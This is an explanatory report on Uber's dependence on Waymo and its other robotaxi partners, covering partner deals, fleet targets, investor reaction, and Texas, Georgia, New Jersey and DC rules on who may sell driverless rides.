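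In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in exchange for shares. It also invested $400 million in Aurora. The sale removed a large expense in a year when the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's ridership, but it left Uber dependent on other companies' software for every robotaxi it offers.

Uber had agreements with more than 25 companies by April 2026, according to S&P Global, and more than 30 by August, according to *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). Those totals overstate how many robotaxi suppliers Uber can choose from, because S&P Global's count includes makers of self-driving trucks and pavement delivery robots.

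### Why one supplier isn't enough

A platform with only one robotaxi supplier can't charge it much if the supplier could fill its cars on its own. This example again uses invented figures: a $20 fare, a $6 running cost per trip, 24 trips a day per car through Uber, and $30 a day per car to attract riders directly. If the supplier could get only 10 trips a day per car through its own app, it would earn more with Uber at any commission below about 47%. That limit would fall to about 24% if it could get 18 trips, and to about 12% if it could get 22. Waymo gains bargaining power with every person who installs its app, even if that person never rides in Austin.

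Other suppliers give Uber some of that power back, because it can send riders a different company's robotaxi if Waymo asks for too much. But this threat works only if the other cars are good enough and there are enough of them. Popa points out that none of Uber's other partners is close to Waymo's scale. Lyft has the same problem. In November 2025 its chief executive, David Risher, called its deal with Waymo a "situationship", acknowledging that Waymo is in the stronger position.

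Depending on one company also leaves Uber with fewer options when something goes wrong. Popa reports that Uber said it learned about the Austin school bus incidents from the news rather than from Waymo. If Uber had stopped offering Waymos over this, it would have had no robotaxis left in the city. With a second supplier, it could suspend one and still offer robotaxis from the other.

In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi compared the AV industry to artificial intelligence, where many people once expected a single model to win but several now compete. Companies that build on these models pick whichever suits the task. He expects AV developers to specialise too, with some doing better in certain cities or types of car, which would make a platform that combines them more valuable.

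The comparison is only partly convincing. A software company can switch AI models in an afternoon, while a new robotaxi supplier needs cars, depots, permits and months of testing in each city. Khosrowshahi acknowledged that AVs are physical and regulated, and argued that this makes Uber's help more important, but it also makes it harder for Uber to replace a supplier that leaves. The leading AI companies also sell both directly to the public and through other companies' products, as Waymo wants to do in Austin and Atlanta. Uber expects some robotaxi developers to do the same, running their own apps and using Uber's for extra customers.

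### Who is carrying riders, and who only plans to

In August 2026 Uber said autonomous vehicles were live on its platform in seven cities. S&P Global listed eight in April, including Phoenix, where Uber no longer offers Waymos. The other seven on the list are Austin, Atlanta, Dallas, Las Vegas, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. Four of these are American, which matches Smart Cities Dive's count of American cities.

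| Supplier | Already on Uber | Announced launches |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin, Atlanta | No new city |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Riyadh | More cities in Europe |
| Avride | Dallas | None named in August |
| Motional | Las Vegas | None named in August |
| Nuro, with Lucid's cars | Not by August | San Francisco Bay Area, by the end of 2026 |
| Wayve | Not by August | London and Tokyo, by the end of 2026 |
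| Baidu | Not on S&P Global's list | London, by the end of 2026; agreement for Dubai |
| Zoox | Not by August | Las Vegas, by the end of 2026 |
| Pony.ai, with Verne | Not by August | Zagreb, by the end of 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Not by August | Los Angeles and San Francisco, 2027 |
| Rivian | Not by August | San Francisco and Miami, 2028 |

The information on most of the planned launches comes from Khosrowshahi's answers on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He also said that Uber counts cities both with and without "vehicle operators", so a city can count as live while a person still sits at the wheel. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have no operator. WeRide began driverless rides on Uber in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. In Dallas, Las Vegas, Dubai and Riyadh, the cars had safety operators when the services opened, though some may run without them now.

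In its written remarks, Uber promised to reach "as many as 15" cities by the end of 2026. ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026) reported this less cautiously, as a plan for eight more. TipRanks reported that Uber's target in November 2025 had been "at least 10", so Uber could fall well short of 15 without missing its original goal. The launches Khosrowshahi listed for the rest of the year would add only four new cities, because Uber already had Motional's cars in Las Vegas when it announced Zoox there.

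Several reports also said that Uber plans to operate in 28 cities by 2028. In the transcript, Khosrowshahi gives that number while describing the NVIDIA partnership, and it seems to refer only to cars using NVIDIA's technology. He expected "many, many more" than 15 markets in 2027 alone.

### Lucid, Nuro and Rivian: money and cars

Uber has put the most money into two American carmakers, Lucid and Rivian. According to Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives*, Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, owns 11.5% of it and has promised to buy at least 35,000 of its Gravity SUVs, up from 20,000 in the original deal. Nuro, a self-driving company Uber has also invested in, supplies the driving system.

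This arrangement divides work that Waymo does alone among three companies. Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the self-driving system and Uber brings the riders, so neither supplier could easily start a rival service by itself. But a delay at either supplier would hold up the cars. By spring 2026 Nuro had a California permit to test the Gravity without a safety driver, but carrying paying passengers requires further permission.

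Lucid is the more obvious risk. In August, after bad news about the company, an analyst asked whether it could still build the cars. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was cutting costs and that Uber's guaranteed order would help. He expected the car to cost $70,000 to $80,000. He also pointed out that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund supports Lucid. The fund is also a large investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board, so his confidence in Lucid isn't entirely independent.

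Uber has agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian and deploy up to 50,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2 model. Electrek reports that the first 10,000 should start arriving in San Francisco and Miami in 2028. Khosrowshahi said the materials would be cheap and called the project "full-stack", meaning that Rivian will supply both the car and the software. That makes Rivian the partner most like Waymo. If the project succeeds, Rivian too could one day decide to take its own bookings, although Uber's investment and orders give Uber more influence over Rivian than it has over Waymo.

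In August, Uber reported that its partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network "over the coming years". Lucid and Rivian account for up to 85,000 of them, or about 70%. Uber may still depend heavily on these two carmakers despite having many partners. Neither had a robotaxi carrying Uber's customers that summer.

### Avride, Wayve and the other developers

Uber has invested in Avride, a robotaxi company based in Austin, and offers its cars in Dallas, where Waymo takes its own bookings. Riders in Dallas can already choose between Waymo's app and Uber's mix of human drivers and Avride cars. Austin riders may have a similar choice from 2028 if Waymo leaves Uber entirely.

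Wayve is a British company whose cars received private hire licences in London in August. Uber expected to launch the service within weeks. A Bloomberg report that Yildirim links to describes the cars as "supervised", so a person would still be ready to take over. Uber also planned to offer Baidu's cars in London, which would give it two suppliers in a city where Waymo wants to use its own app.

Baidu and WeRide, two Chinese companies with robotaxi experience outside the United States, help Uber reach its targets for cities and vehicles. They are unlikely to replace Waymo in Austin or Atlanta, because American rules restrict Chinese technology in connected cars.

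Uber's partner Zoox is owned by Amazon and has its own ride app, so it may need Uber's money or customers less than a start-up would. Zoox gives Uber a useful competitor to Waymo, but it is also another supplier that could leave.

### Services and data

In February 2026 Uber began marketing Uber Autonomous Solutions, a package of services for AV companies. It is meant for companies that may have a good driving system but no customers, depots or experience running a taxi service. In its August remarks, Uber said it can provide services including dispatch, fleet operations, charging, financing, insurance and help with regulators. Electrek reports that Uber is spending $100 million on fast-charging hubs for AVs.

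Uber's services could save a small developer years of work. They also make leaving harder, since a company that gets its insurance, chargers and riders from Uber would have to replace all of them at once. Waymo is less likely to depend on Uber this way because it already has other fleet operators and plenty of riders. The services might still bring Uber some business from companies that take their own bookings, as Lyft has from Waymo in Nashville.

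Uber can also offer its partners driving data. Its AV Labs team is putting hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors on the road to collect millions of miles of data a month. Khosrowshahi said developers are moving from hand-written rules to models that learn to drive from large amounts of data. Examples of rare situations are the hardest to collect, and each developer currently has to find its own. Uber wants to record them once, with more sensors than any single partner needs, and share them with all its partners.

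This could help smaller developers catch up with Waymo, though data from one car doesn't transfer perfectly to a car with different cameras or a different shape. Recordings of human driving also can't show how a robotaxi would have behaved in the same situation. Uber says AV Labs is not an attempt to build another driving system, so Uber still won't have its own if its partners fall behind.

### The $10 billion commitment

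Uber said in August that it expected to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years. Its chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts that the company had already announced most of that spending. Electrek had reported the same total in the spring, divided into roughly $2.5 billion of investments in other companies and $7.5 billion of vehicle purchases.

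The investments usually depend on a partner meeting milestones, and are meant to give Uber priority access to the technology when it is ready. Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. The rest of the money supports depots, property and carmakers that want guaranteed orders before they build anything.

Uber can afford this because it generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running and investing in the business) in the year to June. But that cash must also help pay for share buybacks and the purchase of the food-delivery company Delivery Hero, a deal that OTP Bank's *Uber* puts at nearly $15 billion. So Uber is looking for outside investors to finance some of the cars. If it finds them, it could have a large fleet on its platform without owning most of it.

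### Counting the 700 cars

In Uber's results announcement on 4 November 2026, Khosrowshahi said that about 700 fully autonomous vehicles, far fewer than 120,000, should be on the platform by the end of the year, with more than 2,000 to follow.

Accounts differ on the date of the larger target, 2,000 cars. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) translates Khosrowshahi's statement into French as "d'ici 2027", or "by 2027". Read literally, that would put the 2,000-car target one day after the 700-car target of 31 December 2026. Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* has "in 2027", and the German Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* has "by the end of 2027". Uber most likely means that it will pass 2,000 during 2027.

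ABC Bourse's report doesn't break down the 700 cars by supplier, but if the 500 or more Waymos in Austin and Atlanta are all still there at the end of the year, they will make up at least 71% of the total. All other suppliers together would have at most 200, spread across Uber's other cities. "Fully autonomous" presumably excludes cars with a safety operator, so Uber may have more self-driving cars in Dallas or Riyadh than this total includes.

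To reach 2,000 cars without more Waymos, Uber would need about 1,500 from other companies by the end of 2027, more than seven times as many as it seems to have now. That is plausible if Lucid delivers, since 1,500 is 4% of the Lucid order. Uber's 2,000 cars would be about half as many as Waymo has now. But the change would matter for Uber's bargaining position, because Waymo's share of the driverless cars on Uber's platform would fall from about 71% to 25%.

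### Who could replace Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

Uber has not named another robotaxi supplier to add in either city when exclusivity ends. In August Khosrowshahi said only that he expected Waymo's cars to keep operating there in 2027.

Avride is the most natural candidate for Austin, because it is based there and already works with Uber in Dallas. Zoox has tested its vehicles in both cities. If production goes to plan, Nuro and Lucid may have the most cars to spare by 2028, and a year of service in San Francisco would give Uber some evidence of how well the cars drive. Rivian looks too late to help at first, because its earliest cars are meant for San Francisco and Miami. NVIDIA's 28 cities could include Austin or Atlanta, but Khosrowshahi named only Los Angeles and San Francisco.

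Replacing Waymo's fleet in Austin and Atlanta would take more than 500 cars, about a third of the roughly 1,500 that Uber needs from other companies worldwide by the end of 2027. Uber would also have to supply the Bay Area, London and perhaps a dozen other places, so a smaller replacement fleet is more likely, at least at first. Riders would still get a car because Uber would send human drivers, but their chance of getting a robotaxi would be lower than it is now.

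Uber already has depots, chargers and cleaning crews in both cities, which look after hundreds of Waymos. They would have room for another company's cars if the Waymos left, but might be too full during the overlap in early 2028. A new supplier would also have to map the streets and test its cars before January to be ready on the first day. It is unclear whether another Uber partner can do that testing while exclusivity is still in force.

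### How investors read the split

Uber's shares fell more than 4% on 24 July, the day the notice became public, and closed below $66, their lowest price in more than a year. Uber's reported earnings per share imply that it has about 2.1 billion shares, so the fall cut its market value by roughly $6 billion.

The business in Austin and Atlanta is too small to explain a loss of that size. If 500 Waymos each make 24 trips a day at $20, riders pay about $88 million a year for them, before Waymo takes its share. Uber's customers spent $58 billion across all its services in the second quarter alone. Investors who sold because of the notice were probably less worried about these two cities than about the possibility that a successful robotaxi company no longer needs Uber in any city. Popa reports that such fears had already helped push the shares down by about 20% over the year.

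In *Uber Earnings*, a note for the research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) writes that the firm would prefer Uber to rely on partners that own their vehicles, as Waymo does in Austin. But Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities alone, which makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance autonomous vehicles itself and keep them on its balance sheet.

The cost would be noticeable but not crippling. At $75,000 each, Lucid's 35,000 cars would cost about $2.6 billion. If each lasted five years (again an invented figure), they would lose $525 million in value a year, about 6% of Uber's current operating income before some accounting items. That excludes repairs, interest and Rivian's cars. It also assumes the cars find enough riders, and an owner has to pay for them even if they don't. Szumski adds that a shortage of drivers outside the United States could push Uber to adopt AVs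 faster than it would like. Morningstar nevertheless kept its fair value estimate at $76 a share.

Uber argues that its reach matters more than any one partner. Krishnamurthy said that the 20 largest US cities account for only 30% of Uber's US bookings and 25% of its US profits. In thinly populated areas, fewer than 10% of eligible people had used Uber in the past year, compared with more than half in dense ones. Robotaxi companies have mostly started in big cities, so Uber has a lot of business and room to grow in places they may not reach for years.

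Robotaxis also still account for a tiny share of Uber's trips. Khosrowshahi put it at less than 0.5% of the roughly 300 million weekly total, which includes deliveries. The actual share seems to be much lower. At 30 trips a day each, near the top of the range he gave for cars on Uber, 700 robotaxis would make 147,000 trips a week, or about 0.05%. This supports the view that losing Waymo would do little immediate harm. It is less relevant to investors' long-run worry, which is how many trips robotaxis will take from Uber's drivers in ten years.

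Uber reported that in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where it already competes with Waymo, its trips grew faster in the second quarter than in the first. Its market share in each city was also higher than a year before, even inside the areas that robotaxis serve. If these figures are right, Waymo can grow quickly without shrinking Uber. *The Mobility Stack* (Schackart, 2026), a consumer survey by the investment bank William Blair, also found that regular users made up a growing share of ride-hailing customers and were riding more often, which leaves room for both companies to grow.

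But Uber had used savings on insurance to cut its prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco more than almost anywhere else in the country. Some of its growth there came from cheaper rides, and it can't keep cutting prices forever. Uber also didn't define the market it was measuring, so the gain may have come from Lyft rather than Waymo.

Khosrowshahi compared Uber's position to Google's in AI search, where Google was late but won through its brand and enormous number of users. But Google built its own AI models, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and needs its partners to catch up with Waymo.

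Investors were calmer by November. Uber's shares were up about 4.4% at $71.26 on the afternoon of 4 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). Bloomberg reported Mawakana's interview that day, but Uber had also published its quarterly results and its target of 2,000 driverless cars, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of Waymo's plan.

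## Laws on who may offer robotaxi rides

State law is unlikely to stop Waymo from taking its own bookings in Austin and Atlanta in 2028. Uber has lobbied for rules that could make a robotaxi-only app illegal, but the reported campaigns are in New Jersey and Washington, DC, not in Texas or Georgia.

A robotaxi company generally needs one permission to run cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel and another to sell rides to the public. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo runs the cars and Uber sells the rides, so the main legal question about Waymo's plan is whether Waymo may sell rides too.

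### Texas and Georgia

Texas has explicitly allowed driverless cars since 2017. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company that uses them commercially also needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must certify that its cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the driving system fails, and give the state a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The department can suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public.

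Ride-hailing companies in Texas get a separate permit from the Department of Licensing and Regulation. Legislators wrote the permit law with human drivers in mind, but Tesla obtained a permit for its robotaxi service in 2025.

Both permissions apply statewide, and Waymo already sells rides through its own app in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio. Perez (2026) testified in March that Waymo had launched in those cities the week before (*Testimony before the Maryland Senate Judicial Proceedings Committee In support of SB909*). Waymo presumably has everything Texas requires for direct booking, so it should need little or nothing new from the state for Austin.

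Georgia is less certain because Waymo doesn't yet take its own bookings there. A 2017 law lets a car operate without a driver if it is registered and insured, can obey traffic laws and can stop safely after a failure. Georgia's Department of Public Safety licenses ride-hailing companies. Uber now sells the rides in Atlanta, so Waymo may need its own licence. The state's ride-hailing law describes companies that connect passengers with drivers, so it isn't obvious how it applies to a company with no drivers. The state might require Waymo to hold a different licence for carrying passengers. This looks like paperwork rather than a serious obstacle, and Waymo has a year to complete it.

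| | Texas | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Running cars without drivers | Authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles | Legal if the cars meet the state's conditions |
| Selling rides | Statewide ride-hailing permit | State licence, though the category is unclear for robotaxis |
| Waymo's own bookings today | Dallas, Houston and San Antonio | None |
| Anything new for 2028? | Probably not | Possibly a licence |

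### What Austin and Atlanta can do

Neither city can do much to block Waymo's app. Texas bars cities from regulating how autonomous vehicles operate and from setting their own rules for ride-hailing companies. Uber and Lyft left Austin in 2016 after voters kept a city rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted, and returned the next year when the state overrode it. Georgia also reserves most regulation of ride-hailing for the state. The Atlanta drivers' union has suggested a cap on robotaxis, among other measures, but Axios reports that some of its proposals would require state action.

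The main exception is each city's main airport, which the city owns. Both states let airports set conditions and fees for companies that pick up passengers there. Waymo could therefore launch its app without either city's approval, but it might still need an agreement with each city before serving its airport. The cities also control land use, which could affect where Waymo puts new depots and chargers.

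### The 85% proposal in New Jersey

In July 2026, WIRED reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated wording for a New Jersey law on robotaxis. According to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), the law would require that, for three years, human drivers complete 85% of rides on any platform that offered driverless service.

If a platform provided 1,000 trips, human drivers would have to make at least 850 of them, leaving no more than 150 for robotaxis. An app with only robotaxis couldn't provide any trips, because robotaxis would make 100% of them.

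Waymo could comply by recruiting drivers, but it would need more than 2,200 of them to run 200 robotaxis. This assumes that each robotaxi makes 24 trips a day and each driver makes 12. For every 24 robotaxi trips, the platform would need 136 trips by human drivers, for a total of 160. The 200 robotaxis would therefore require 27,200 human-driven trips a day.

Putting the cars on Uber's or Lyft's app would be much easier, and that would give those companies a strong position in negotiations. With the $20 fare and $6 running cost from the earlier example, a supplier that couldn't sell rides directly would still cover its running costs at any commission below 70%. It would also have to pay for the car, and competition between Uber and Lyft should keep the commission well below 70%. But Waymo would lose the bargaining power that its own app gives it.

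The rule could limit Uber too. In late March 2025, Waymo provided 20% of Uber's rides in Austin. If an 85% rule had applied to the city alone, Uber would have had to replace at least a quarter of those robotaxi trips with human-driven ones, or add enough human-driven trips to bring the robotaxi share down to 15%. If the rule counted trips across a whole state, Uber could probably comply without changing anything. It is unclear from the published accounts over what area or period New Jersey would count trips.

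The pending bill, Senate Bill 1677, does not include Uber's proposal. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would create a three-year pilot without setting a minimum share for human drivers or requiring a hybrid network. The Senate Transportation Committee approved this version on 11 May and sent it to the budget committee the same day, according to Bill Sponsor's *New Jersey Senate Bill 1677* (2026). New Jersey Monitor's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026) reported that the Assembly's version was still waiting for a hearing that month. The Senate bill was still pending in mid-July, and Uber's wording had not become law.

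Even without Uber's addition, the bill would make a robotaxi service difficult to run. A company would have to test its cars for 50,000 miles on New Jersey roads with a person in the driver's seat before removing that person. The cars would have to avoid school zones, construction zones and places with many pedestrian collisions, and robotaxis could use only designated highways. Amirah Hussain of the state's Chamber of Commerce told New Jersey Monitor that barring the cars from pedestrian-heavy areas would "block out urban zones", where demand is often greatest. The bill also requires cameras plus two other types of sensor, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only cars, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

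### Uber's reasons

Uber makes its public case for hybrid networks in its policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026). The paper argues for a gradual transition but doesn't mention the 85% figure.

Its first concern is drivers' livelihoods. Worldwide, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers work fewer than 20 hours a week on its platform, and many treat it as a safety net. Uber estimates that one AV in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time and the car is online for most of the day. It also reports that drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with robotaxi-only services, but stayed steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where its app also offered AV rides.

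Figures from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, cast doubt on that contrast. Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill* reports that hourly pay fell by 6.9% in San Francisco over a year and by 5.3% in Austin. If those figures are right, drivers in Austin did only slightly better, even though Waymo's cars there were on Uber's app. Tesla's separate service may have contributed to the fall in Austin, and Uber and Gridwise may measure an hour differently. But the figures give drivers little reason to expect a hybrid network alone to protect their pay.

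Uber's second argument is that some passengers need a person to fold a wheelchair or help them into the car, which a robotaxi can't do. This is a good reason to keep human drivers available, but it doesn't justify requiring that they make 85% of the trips on every platform. Lawmakers could instead require all ride-hailing companies to serve disabled passengers better.

Uber also argues that people need reliable service when bad weather or a blackout stops the robotaxis, and in places robotaxis don't go. Those places include 8,000 US cities that Uber serves but thinks are unlikely to suit AVs in the foreseeable future. But Uber can provide rides in both cases without a new law, unless too many of its drivers quit.

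A limit on the number of robotaxis would slow the loss of driving work more directly than the 85% rule. The limit would apply equally to cars on Waymo's app and on Uber's, while the 85% rule would favour companies that already have thousands of drivers.

Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that Uber and organised labour had sometimes been on the same side and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis (Sellers, 2026, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*). He also made clear that the union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive said that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose."

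### Waymo's objections

Waymo says hybrid-network rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven ride-hailing apps in several cities without them, Sellers reports. The choice riders have in San Francisco between Waymo, Uber and Lyft supports this argument. But the argument doesn't fully answer Uber's concern about drivers, who could still lose work as Waymo adds cars.

Waymo also relies on its safety record. New Jersey 101.5 reported a claim that Waymo's cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that held in New Jersey, a rule that kept people driving 85% of trips would lead to more injuries as well as less business for Waymo. In its paper, Uber agrees that AVs could prevent many deaths, but argues that public trust also depends on how companies introduce them.

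### The failed bill in Washington, DC

Washington, DC, allows companies to test AVs only with an operator in the car. Councilmember Charles Allen and two colleagues introduced the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) on 1 May. The bill would have created a permit for commercial driverless service without requiring a hybrid network.

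Waymo supported the bill. Uber opposed it, arguing that it could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*. Popa (2026) reports in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* that Uber wanted any robotaxi service in the District to have human drivers on the same platform. Greg Rogers, who runs a pro-technology group called the Innovation Majority, described this as an attempt at "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to benefit a particular company. *The push for driverless DC* notes that Rogers is a former Waymo policy campaigns lead.

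The bill had other opponents. At a July hearing, unions and drivers warned about safety and job losses, while industry witnesses objected to a 15-cent-per-mile tax, a limit of 200 vehicles per fleet and a ban on paid rides until 2028, according to Fischer and Reinstein's *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (2026). Waymo's Matt Walsh said the company didn't want a cap that kept it from serving the city effectively, but Waymo seemed unconcerned about the mileage tax, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

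Allen's revised bill, published in November, halved the mileage tax and gave drivers the right to bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). It kept the limit of 200 vehicles per operator, added a citywide limit of 800 and removed the process for raising the cap without new legislation. Uber estimates that each AV does the work of four drivers, so 800 robotaxis would do the work of 3,200 drivers, about 9% of the roughly 35,000 gig workers whose jobs were discussed at the hearing.

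*Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reported that the council's transportation committee voted the bill down on 12 November. For now, Uber has stopped a law it thought would favour Waymo, but it hasn't won a hybrid-network rule. Supporters of robotaxis would need a new bill to try again.

### Waymo and high licence fees

Waymo has reportedly sought rules that could keep out competitors too. IT之家, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Waymo favours high licence fees for new AV operators. The summary gives no place, amount or reply from Waymo. Begeek reported that Waymo didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on its wider dispute with Uber. The published parts of Waymo's later statement don't mention fees.

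Such fees could help large companies, as the first version of the DC bill shows. It set a $1 million application fee and a $5 million fee for a three-year permit. A company with 200 cars would have paid $30,000 per car, or about $27 a day. A start-up with 20 cars would have paid $300,000 per car, or about $274 a day, which is more than a car earned after running costs in the earlier example of 24 trips through Uber.

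The revised bill replaced these charges with a $15,000 application fee and $750 per vehicle. The larger company would have paid a total of $825 per car and the smaller one $1,500, a much lower barrier than the original charges.

Waymo supported the original bill, which fits the report that it favours high fees. But it may have accepted the fees only so that it could operate in Washington, where it would have had to pay them too, so the evidence that it actively wants them is weak. By contrast, WIRED obtained documents showing Uber's proposal for New Jersey.

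### Could similar rules reach Texas or Georgia?

No published report describes a proposal for an 85% rule or a mandatory hybrid network in either state. The closest thing is in Atlanta, where Axios reports that Uber has advocated a managed system with both human drivers and AVs. This is a policy position rather than a bill, and it wouldn't prevent Waymo from opening its app.

Legislators could still change the law before January 2028. The Texas legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, and Georgia's legislature meets every year. A hybrid-network rule would be a sharp change for Texas, where Waymo already runs its own app in three cities. A strict version would shut down all three services.

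Congress has also been considering national rules for autonomous vehicles, and senators disagree about how much power to leave to the states, according to eWeek. The federal government generally regulates vehicle design and safety, while states and cities regulate ride-hailing. Unless Congress changed that division, a national safety standard wouldn't necessarily stop a state from deciding who may sell robotaxi rides.
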